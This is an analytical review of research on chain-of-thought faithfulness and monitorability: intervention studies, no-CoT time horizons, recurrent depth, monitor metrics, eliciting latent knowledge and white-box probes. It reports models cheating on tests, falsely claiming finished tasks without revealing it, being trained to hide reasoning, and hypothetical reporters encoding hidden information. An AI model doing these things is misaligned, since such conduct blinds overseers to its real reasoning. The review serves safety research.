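Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps. They planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The model could then ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

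| Benchmark | Gemma's normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps seem to matter more on the benchmarks that Gemma finds harder, but the kinds of planted error also differed between benchmarks. Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators in GSM8K, while in the other two benchmarks they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. To separate the two effects, they also tested false statements in GSM8K, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in BBH's multi-step arithmetic, which did so 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error were the same, the rate still ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology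 to 53.7% in "global facts".

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. The 0.8% figure probably understates how much the type of error can matter on a particular task. In BBH's three computational tasks, which include multi-step arithmetic, false statements led to wrong answers 19% to 24% of the time, far less often than changed numbers did in multi-step arithmetic.

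A wrong answer after a planted error also doesn't prove that the model followed the error, since models go wrong more often on hard tasks anyway. Jia and Mu support their reading with the finding that words from the planted error reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer. However, two people checked a sample by hand and judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of one group of BBH cases labelled as following it. The 40.9% figure may therefore be too high, though Jia and Mu say the direction of the trend does not depend on these cases.

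The study is less informative about whether the model ignored an error or corrected it, which matters because a model has to read an error to correct it. A second language model made this judgement, and it classed between 4% and 89% of the right answers as ignoring the error, depending on the wording of its instructions.

The trend also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. It was weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, which generally followed planted errors less often. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, but any such effect could only have been indirect, because DeepSeek trained this model to imitate reasoning written by its larger R1 model, which had gone through reinforcement learning.

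### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence on its own and recorded how often it still gave its original answer, which they call sufficiency. These are some of their results for judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and for GSM8K:

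| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
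| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most general-purpose models write reasoning they do not use, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use it. Their evidence for the second claim is fairly weak. They place Grok-4's reasoning mode, which had low necessity, among the models without such training. But they acknowledge that xAI has not said how it trained the model and that they classified it by its behaviour, so it cannot count as independent support. The DeepSeek models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were trained to imitate R1, as the 7-billion one was. MiniMax and Nemotron also fit the pattern poorly.

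Difficulty could explain some of these results. Small models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters averaged 55% necessity on GSM8K, much more than GPT-5.4 or Claude. Its grade-school problems are fairly hard for the small models but easy for the large ones. Basu and Chakraborty also cite contrary evidence about reinforcement learning from Han and colleagues, who found that rewarding models only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

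The result for o4-mini, the most striking in the table, may also be distorted by failures to answer. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed after seeing one sentence would match its original answer about half the time. The o4-mini model matched it 1.6% of the time, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer when its reasoning was incomplete. If so, its 88.3% necessity on reviews mostly measures those failures and is weak evidence about whether the content of each sentence mattered. The same failures could have affected its mathematics score, where there is no similar guessing rate to compare against.

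Kimi-K2.5's results show why low necessity is hard to interpret. The model solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without, but deleting any one sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty infer that the model needs to write something but that the content of the steps doesn't matter. But the content may matter, and the remaining sentences may repeat or imply what the deleted one contained, as in the additions where Kang and colleagues had to edit both copies of a number. The 2% figure is also doubtful. Without reasoning, Kimi scored 3% on reviews, far below the 50% it would get by guessing. Basu and Chakraborty tried three stricter answer formats, got 0% each time, and concluded that formatting was not the problem. But a score of zero on a two-way choice suggests that the model is not giving answers the test can parse.

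The experiments with made-up tasks are more useful, because they compare the same model under different conditions. Necessity was higher for reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, than for reviews with a single clear signal. It rose from 3% to 35% for Claude, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary barely changed necessity (15.4% against 14.1%), although the model wrote more steps.

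### Overwriting a step inside the network

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, intervened on the activations of two small Qwen3 models. They gave the models lists of facts about invented names and asked them to find the name reached by following two to six links. The models had to write the name they reached at each link.

For each link, the researchers made a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the model would write a different name at that point. They then used activation patching to copy the network's activations at that name into the original run. They counted an intervention as a success only if the final answer changed to the one the new name implied. This test is stricter than those in the other two studies, and it matches the definition of a causally used step.

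For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the interventions at the eighth of its 36 layers succeeded, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied the activations to a random position. Copying them after the model had answered had no effect. By the twentieth layer, the effect of copying a step had also disappeared, which suggests that the network had read the written name by then.

Editing the written name directly had the predicted effect more often, 88.2% of the time. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane matched the two tests item by item, 111 items changed only under text editing and 14 only under patching. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models use their written steps, especially on the easiest problems, where the gap was about 20 points.

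This conclusion doesn't quite follow. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later positions can still attend to it, while a text edit changes every layer. The researchers also patched the underlying fact in the prompt and had the model write its reasoning again. This should almost always change the answer, but it did so only 83% of the time, less often than editing the written name did. So patching seems to miss some real effects, and 76.9% is not far below the most it could have detected. Patching can also overstate effects when the activations come from a run with a different prompt, as these did. Editing the text is a more direct test of whether a model uses it.

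### How far the measures explain the disagreements

The studies differ on how task difficulty affects models' reliance on their reasoning. Jia and Mu found that models relied on it more when the task was harder. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results, Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of links, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six.

The definitions of success probably explain part of this. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as evidence that the model used the step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane require one particular answer, so the model must follow all the remaining links correctly. A weak model can accept the new name, make a mistake two links later, and count as not having used the step. Text edits worked much less often for Qwen3-1.7B with six links than with two, which is consistent with this. As tasks get harder, models make more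 mistakes, which raises Jia and Mu's measure and lowers Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's.

"Harder" also means different things in the two studies. Qwen3-4B produced a correct, properly formatted solution to 224 of the 250 lookup problems, so even six links were not very hard for it. Each new name depends on the one just written, so reading the text is the easy way to find the next name, however long the chain.

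The other disagreement concerns models trained to reason. Basu and Chakraborty's DeepSeek models seemed to depend heavily on their written steps in mathematics, while Jia and Mu's smaller one was relatively insensitive to planted errors. Both findings could be right, because a model that reads its reasoning carefully can correct a wrong number and still be unable to replace a missing one. Such a model would have high necessity and low error propagation.

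Jia and Mu kept only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly, as did Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane. For Qwen3-1.7B, this and the format requirement left 120 of 250 runs. Both studies therefore leave out the model's own steps that led it to a wrong answer, a limitation they share with Yu and colleagues' measure of necessity.

The evidence suggests that how much large language models use their written reasoning depends on the task, since differences between tasks appear within individual models when the method stays the same. It does not support a single figure for large language models in general.

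### The argument that hard tasks require written reasoning

Another approach is to argue that on some tasks a model has no alternative to using its text. The argument of Korbak and colleagues that long computations have to pass through the text is of this kind. Spelled out, it has roughly five steps:

1. To produce one token, a transformer passes its activations through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence.
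2. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers again only through the token that the model writes. Later positions can read the activations at earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so this adds no extra depth.
3. If a task needs a longer sequence of dependent operations than the network has room for, part of the computation must therefore pass through the text.
4. The dangerous tasks that overseers worry about need sequences that long.
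5. An overseer can understand the text that carries the computation.

The first three steps are close to mathematical facts about ordinary transformers. Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem on following chains of links is an example, although it depends on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory. The main difficulty is working out how long a sequence of operations a task needs. A person would follow 100 toggles of a light switch one at a time, but a network can combine them in seven rounds. The third step applies to the shortest method the network can use, which may be much shorter than the one a person would write down.

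The fifth step can also fail, as it did for Liu and colleagues' models that reasoned in a code. But the argument depends most on the fourth step, and whether that step holds depends on the harmful act as much as on the network. Some harmful acts require very little reasoning. A model may provide a dangerous fact in one sentence, and an agent may need no plan to delete a file it should not. Sabotaging a research project for several weeks without anyone noticing is much more likely to require long reasoning.

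Even then, the incriminating part of the reasoning may be short. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026 on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, makes this objection by comparing the chain of thought to a notebook that the secret police can read. A revolutionary can use the notebook to track train times and prices, as long as he keeps the plot out of it. Similarly, an agent that sabotages a program might need thousands of words of reasoning to write the program but only a few steps to decide where to put the flaw.

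The fourth step therefore needs the stronger claim that the part of the reasoning that reveals the harm is itself too long for the network to do internally. This claim is harder to defend, and whether it is true depends on how much a given model can do internally.

### How much models can do without writing

Researchers measure what a model can do without written reasoning by making it answer immediately and comparing its success on problems with the time people need to solve them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a summary of the June 2026 paper *Think Fast*, reports such measurements on 43 benchmarks from different fields. A model's 50% time horizon is the typical time a person needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. Its no-CoT time horizon is the same measure when the model must answer without written reasoning.

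A horizon is a midpoint, and models do not suddenly fail beyond it. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

where $h$ is the horizon. A model with a 6-minute horizon would solve half of the 6-minute problems and about 13% of the 40-minute ones. With a 40-minute horizon, it would solve about 87% of the 6-minute problems and half of the 40-minute ones. For safety, the first model's 13% may matter as much as its horizon, because a model that gets many opportunities needs to succeed only occasionally.

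Redwood Research warns that reasoning which never appears as text, besides being unreadable, might drift further from human patterns of thought. Models learn to write from human writing, which constrains their written reasoning but not the reasoning they do without text.

The latest measurements are the UK AI Security Institute's findings of December 2026. According to a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written work, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. That is nearly seven times the highest figure for any model the institute had tested before, which was about 6 minutes. Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the institute's report, say that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

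The institute's first estimate for Astra, in September, was lower, at about 30 minutes according to *astra is hard to monitor*. It came from an external evaluation included in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute warned then that it had had little time for testing and that the figure might be too high because of contamination, since Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. Contamination would inflate a no-CoT score in particular, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to work it out. The later, higher estimate makes it less likely that the September result was just a product of rushed testing, but it does not rule out contamination.

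The forty minutes a student takes also do not measure how many operations the network performs in sequence. The student may spend much of that time trying methods that fail, recalling theorems or doing arithmetic carefully. A network may select the right method immediately and run several calculations in parallel. The measurements so far concern mathematics, and it is unclear how well they apply to planning a deception or a cyberattack.

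With these reservations, the fourth step of the necessity argument looks considerably weaker for Astra than for the models available when Korbak and colleagues published the argument in 2025. If a frontier model could do only a few minutes' worth of work internally, it was reasonable to assume that serious sabotage would leave traces in the text. For a model that can do around 40 minutes' worth internally, that assumption is still plausible for long projects, but much less so for any single decision within one.

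### What raises the ability

OpenAI's lifecycle study of November 2026 examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on model-written text affect monitorability. Its two proxies for monitorability were no-CoT capability and CoT controllability (how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning when instructed to).

Its measure of pretraining was perplexity, which is a way of expressing the ordinary language-model loss $L$:

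$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

The rise OpenAI reported in models' capability without a chain of thought accompanied lower perplexity before fine-tuning, and some architectural changes also increased that capability. If the average loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, for example, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7, as if the model were choosing among fewer equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability.

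The link with perplexity makes sense because most pretraining text gives conclusions without the working behind them. If a web page states that 17 × 24 = 408 without showing the calculation, a model can assign a high probability to 408 only by remembering it or computing it internally. Pretraining therefore rewards direct routes to an answer wherever authors left out their working. The written and direct routes tie on loss only later, when developers train the model on examples that include the working. By then, a better base model has more direct routes.

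draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same relationship and asks all frontier laboratories to publish it for their own models. The post treats lower perplexity as a cause of the greater ability. This is plausible, but newer models also differ from older ones in their data, size and later training, so a correlation across generations is not enough to isolate the effect of perplexity.

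OpenAI's summary links reinforcement learning and model-written data to controllability, so their connection to no-CoT capability is less clear. The two proxies may be related, however. Tomek Korbak, who co-led the 2025 paper and was at OpenAI when Astra came out, said that controllability had been strongly correlated with no-CoT capability across a few generations of models. He also said that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Astra followed instructions about what to write in 60.9% of reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither proxy measures monitorability directly, since a model that can reason silently or control its text may still write out its reasoning.

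### Recurrent depth

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique is recurrent depth, and models that use it are also called looped transformers.

An ordinary transformer sends its activations through each layer once before it writes a token. A looped transformer sends them through some of its layers several times. If $p$ layers come before the loop, $b$ layers are inside it and $s$ come after, and the network goes around $r$ times, then the number of layers that the activations pass through in sequence is

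$$D=p+rb+s$$

For example, a network with 80 layers, 40 of them inside a loop that runs twice, has a depth of 120. The loop adds depth without adding parameters, which is part of its appeal.

Recurrent depth raises the limit in the first step of the necessity argument but leaves the second step intact. The network can do more before each token, but its results still have to pass through the written token to return to the first layer. Critics at the time worried about a more radical design, often called "neuralese", in which the network passes its internal activations from one position to the next without converting them to text. That would remove the second step. A loop that could run indefinitely would have much the same effect, because it would remove the limit in the first step.

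Astra seems to be far from either extreme. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Several critics became less alarmed after this. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had called the reported design possibly the worst single development for AI safety so far, was mainly concerned that OpenAI or its competitors would increase the number of loops.

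A factor of two is reassuring about neuralese, but it doesn't show that the extra depth had little effect. If a task has to be done one step at a time, doubling the depth at most doubles the number of steps the network can handle. But if the network can combine steps in pairs, each extra round doubles that number, so going from 7 rounds to 14 raises it from 128 to 16,384. The statement also compares Astra with GPT-4 rather than with Astra's immediate predecessor, and two models that are each within a factor of two of GPT-4 could differ from each other by a factor of four.

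### Did the architecture cause Astra's drop in monitorability?

OpenAI's position is that it mostly did not. Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to architectural changes or to directly training the chain of thought (CoT) to look a certain way. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that the ability to rely on CoT monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki attributes this partly to better pretraining, which makes models smarter without verbal reasoning, and to models' growing ability to reason about their own reasoning. Pachocki also cites a change in how people use models. A model's reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

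The commentary *astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability explains much of the decline, but not all of it. Its author would have expected a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general capabilities, not 30. The commentary also notes that an OpenAI paper from March 2026 found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, the opposite of what happened with Astra. Recurrent depth is one known change that could account for some of the difference. draganover similarly argues that architectural improvements such as looping can increase no-CoT ability beyond the effect of perplexity.

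An unexplained gap is fairly weak evidence for any particular cause. Contamination could explain part of it, and so could changes in the training data that OpenAI has not described. But OpenAI's lifecycle study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so Astra's architectural changes probably had some effect.

One test is to fit the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT horizon using only models without loops, then check whether Astra is above the line. If it is well above, something other than perplexity contributed. If it is on the line, the architecture may still have contributed, because loops may also lower perplexity. Recurrent depth would then have raised Astra's no-CoT ability by making it better at predicting text, and the gain could not be attributed to "intelligence" or "architecture" alone. A better experiment, which OpenAI could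 do at a small scale, would train otherwise identical models with and without loops and compare their no-CoT ability at equal perplexity.

If loops caused much of the drop, OpenAI could remove them with some loss of performance. If better prediction of text caused it, every laboratory that improves its base models will see the same decline, and the commentary is right that OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying one. Pachocki was also an author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report changes of this kind (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

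### Being able to skip the text and actually skipping it

No-CoT tests remove the written reasoning, so they measure what a model can do without it, not whether the model uses it when it is available. A model with a 40-minute horizon on these tests could still rely on its written reasoning for every problem, just as someone who can add in their head may still copy the total from a piece of paper.

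Basu and Chakraborty's data offer some evidence that individual sentences of written reasoning matter more when the reasoning improves accuracy more. For 22 combinations of model and task, they compared accuracy with and without written reasoning and measured how often deleting a sentence changed the answer. In nine combinations, reasoning improved accuracy by no more than 20 points, and in all nine, deleting a sentence changed the answer less than 20% of the time. In the other 13, where reasoning improved accuracy by more than 20 points, individual sentences mattered in only seven.

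This fits Jia and Mu's finding that planted errors rarely affected Gemma on the problems it found easiest. It also suggests that as no-CoT horizons grow, models will ignore their written steps on more tasks. But deleting single sentences can miss reasoning that the model uses redundantly, and models like Kimi scored low without reasoning, which may have put some combinations in the wrong group. A stronger test would check whether a model can answer each problem without reasoning, then edit its reasoning on that same problem.

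None of the three intervention studies tested Astra. Astra writes less reasoning than earlier models, which gives an overseer less to read but doesn't show whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. Outside researchers cannot easily compare its performance with and without written reasoning, because OpenAI has not released the setting that turns its reasoning off.

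## What an overseer can infer from a readable step

An overseer who sees only correct steps and correct answers cannot tell a stepwise model from a skip-step one. A mistake that carries through from a step to the answer is better evidence, but more capable models make fewer such mistakes, so their ordinary output provides less of this evidence.

The general argument against relying on readable steps goes roughly as follows:

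1. A model that uses its written steps and a model that ignores them can have the same training score.
2. When the scores are equal, inductive bias decides which of the two training produces.
3. Nothing guarantees that this bias favours the model that uses its steps.
4. So a readable step is not, by itself, evidence of how the model reached its answer.
5. Overseers need to know how the model reached its answer.
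6. They have no better evidence of this than the written steps.
7. So overseers cannot safely rely on readable steps.

The necessity argument against premise 1 is that a model that ignored its written steps would score worse on a long enough task. Wang and colleagues' finding that small models favored error-free written steps is relevant to premise 3, but it may not hold for large models.

A reader could accept everything up to step 4 and still raise two other objections. One is that premise 5 is false because text can reveal what a model will do even if the model doesn't use the text. The other is that premise 6 is false because overseers can examine a model's activations as well as its text.

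### Informative text that the model does not use

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished between reasoning as computation and reasoning as rationalization. In the first, the model needs the text to reach its result, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. In the second, the text only gives an account of a result the model could have reached without it.

A rationalization can still be true, and therefore useful to an overseer, even though it has no effect on what the model does. For example, if a model has already settled internally on cheating in a coding test and then writes that it is going to cheat, a monitor that reads the sentence can raise the alarm.

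The distinction matters more when training pushes a model to change its text. A model that needs its written reasoning will do worse at the task if it leaves out the incriminating part. If the text is a rationalization, training can change or remove it without hurting performance, and a monitor that used to work may stop working. So the first objection is right that text can be useful to an overseer even if the model doesn't use it, but such text is less dependable evidence.

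Some measures of monitorability cover only what a reader could learn from the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score written reasoning for legibility and coverage, where coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several frontier models' reasoning on difficult benchmarks scored highly. But a skip-step model's correct steps would also score highly, because neither score depends on whether the model used those steps. The paper recommends using the scores to complement tests on models that deliberately try to evade monitoring.

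### Measuring what a monitor can predict

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Under this definition, the text does not have to reflect the model's internal reasoning. Monitorability does depend on the monitor, since accurate reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that cannot read French.

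The study's measure is

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the property that it does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs. If the monitor flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 honest runs, the TPR is 0.8, the TNR is 0.9 and their product, the g-mean², is 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right in 80% of these runs, but its g-mean² would be zero. One that flags runs by tossing a coin would get 0.25.

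Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because it does not depend on how often a model misbehaves. This makes it a sensible way to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but it does not show what share of a monitor's alarms are correct, which matters in deployment. In the example, two thirds of the alarms are correct. If the model cheated in only 2% of runs, the g-mean² would still be 0.72, but only about 14% of the alarms would be correct.

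To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test to find out:

- In intervention tests, they change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to tell whether the change influenced the model.
- In process tests, they use mathematics and physics problems for which human experts have listed every solution they know of. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor checks whether one of those solutions appears in the reasoning.
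- In outcome tests, the result itself shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

The intervention tests score monitors somewhat generously. In one of the study's illustrations, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, so the hint must be responsible for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers. Since nobody can tell which ones, a monitor receives the maximum sensitivity score if it flags 71% of the hinted answers. But the model in this illustration follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint is actually responsible for about 94% of the hinted answers, and the monitor could miss a quarter of those and still receive the maximum score.

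Process tests come closest to measuring how a model reached its answer, but they don't show whether the model used the text it wrote. A model could work out a solution internally and then write down the theorem it had used. The monitor would correctly identify the theorem, even if deleting it from the text would not have changed the answer.

The main findings were fairly encouraging. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitorability dropped noticeably partway through one of two large reinforcement learning runs, but there was no lasting decline in either. Running a smaller model for longer gave similar capability and better monitorability but used more computing power. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

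When researchers asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the new reasoning, the monitor's predictions improved in many of the tests. The model wrote this reasoning after it had acted, so the reasoning cannot have caused the action. This result bears on the first objection because it is good evidence that text can be informative about an action without having caused it.

The clearest monitoring failures, however, came from tasks in which the model's tools did not work or essential information was missing. The model could misbehave just by saying that it had finished the task. This takes little or no reasoning, and some models did it without writing anything that revealed it. Monitoring was therefore less reliable where the model did not need its reasoning to misbehave, as the distinction between computation and rationalization would suggest.

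Guan and colleagues also trained models to hide their reasoning, to check that their evaluations would detect this. They rewarded one model for making its later actions hard to predict. It wrote much less and sometimes produced filler words such as "Weasel", and its scores fell sharply. They penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on tests, and its scores fell in only one of 13 evaluations. A developer with a narrower set of evaluations could easily have missed that drop.

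All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made the reasoning of OpenAI's models look easier to monitor than that of other companies' models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same measure with open Qwen models as monitors, but treats monitorability as a property of the monitored model alone. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the French example and makes scores from different monitors look more comparable than they are.

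The findings also describe models from 2025, before the drop in monitorability that came with GPT-6 Astra.

### When nobody can check the answer

All of these tests depend on someone knowing the truth. Overseers will also want to ask about situations that people cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary security system to show why this is hard.

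SmartVault is a system that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while a picture of it covers the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

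The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. At least two reporters would do perfectly on the simple cases:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in the room, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
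- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It then works out what a person who had seen them would believe.

If a thief hides the theft well enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there. The two have equal training loss because they disagree only outside the training data. In the mango example, a buyer could find out which model relied on colour by testing the models on mangoes from another market. In the diamond example, people cannot collect the examples that would separate the two reporters, because they would label those examples wrongly.

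Mistakes in the training labels make matters worse by giving a human simulator lower loss than a direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and hidden tampering fools them in 10. A perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,990.

Simplicity may also favour the simulator. The translator has to convert the predictor's representation of the world into a human one, and this conversion could become very complicated as predictors improve, while the human reasoning that the simulator has to model stays the same. But the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, and the simulator has to compute from the video what a human would believe. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that translation was the more natural solution. Like the counting argument, the case for the simulator depends on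 assumptions about what counts as simple in training.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for training methods that would produce a direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by how they could fail:

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, because the translator distinguishes a real diamond from a picture of one | The simulator uses the state as a source of random numbers and picks any situation that a person would think possible |
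| Penalise reporters whose internals would help another model predict human beliefs | The simulator scrambles its model of human reasoning so that nothing else can easily use it |
| Reward answers that help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations | The reporter hides information in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check |
| Penalise large changes in the answers after small changes in the predictor's state | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
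| Penalise reporters that read many of the predictor's activations | What a person would believe sometimes depends on fewer activations than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it answers questions but does not reveal the video | The compression is itself based on simulated human beliefs |

These failures are hypothetical. The center rejects a method if it would fail in even one logically and physically possible scenario, however unlikely. The failures show that none of these methods guarantees a direct translator, which supports premise 3, but they give little evidence of how often training would produce a human simulator. The center was not even sure that the failure of the compression proposal was computationally feasible. In practice, it expected the best compression to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

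To find out what a language model knows, Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for directions in its activations that distinguish true statements from false ones, without using labels. Their method relies on consistency, since a statement and its negation should receive opposite values. This avoids human labelling errors, but an imaginary person's beliefs would be roughly consistent too, so consistency alone cannot distinguish them from the truth.

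*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under several levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. At deployment, the developers ask the model to behave as if its evaluator were ideal. They hope it has learned how better oversight changes the right answer and will extend the pattern. But every evaluator in training is fallible, so the model could instead learn to predict what an extremely careful person would believe. Such a model would be a better human simulator, but hidden tampering could still make its answers wrong.

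### Reading the activations instead

The second objection is that overseers don't have to rely on text, because they can build white-box monitors, which examine a model's activations directly. Interest in these monitors has grown as models have become better at reasoning without writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

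White-box monitors can catch some problems that a text monitor would miss, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They therefore weaken premise 6 without refuting it.

The simplest white-box monitor is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations from labelled examples. For a property such as deception, the labels usually come from people, so a probe could learn to detect either deception itself or what people would recognise as deception. These two outcomes correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator. A small probe cannot simulate a person on its own, but a large language model probably already represents what people would believe, because this helps it predict what they write. The probe could read that representation.

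Some readouts avoid human labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens, which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It is based on Jacobians, which measure how a network's later values respond to small changes in earlier ones. In this preliminary work, the lens found intermediate results in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses did. Because the lens is derived mostly from the network's own behaviour, it has less opportunity to learn what a human labeller would say.

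In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the more optimistic working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, knowing what a neuron represents does not show that a particular answer depended on it. Hermann and Lampinen, for example, could often recover an easy cue from a network that did not need it to predict the label.

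### Translating activations into text

The most readable white-box tools translate activations into ordinary language. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. These models are close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation $h$ without showing it correct descriptions. A second language model, the reconstructor, estimates $h$ from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both models to make the estimate as close to $h$ as possible.

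The descriptions became more informative during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported findings like this with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. In a separate test, AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

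But the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not require a true description. Suppose two kinds of activation differ in whether the model suspects a test. The verbalizer could describe one as "a question about cooking" and the other as "a question about baking", and the reconstructor could still learn which activation each phrase stood for. This private code would have the same loss as a true description.

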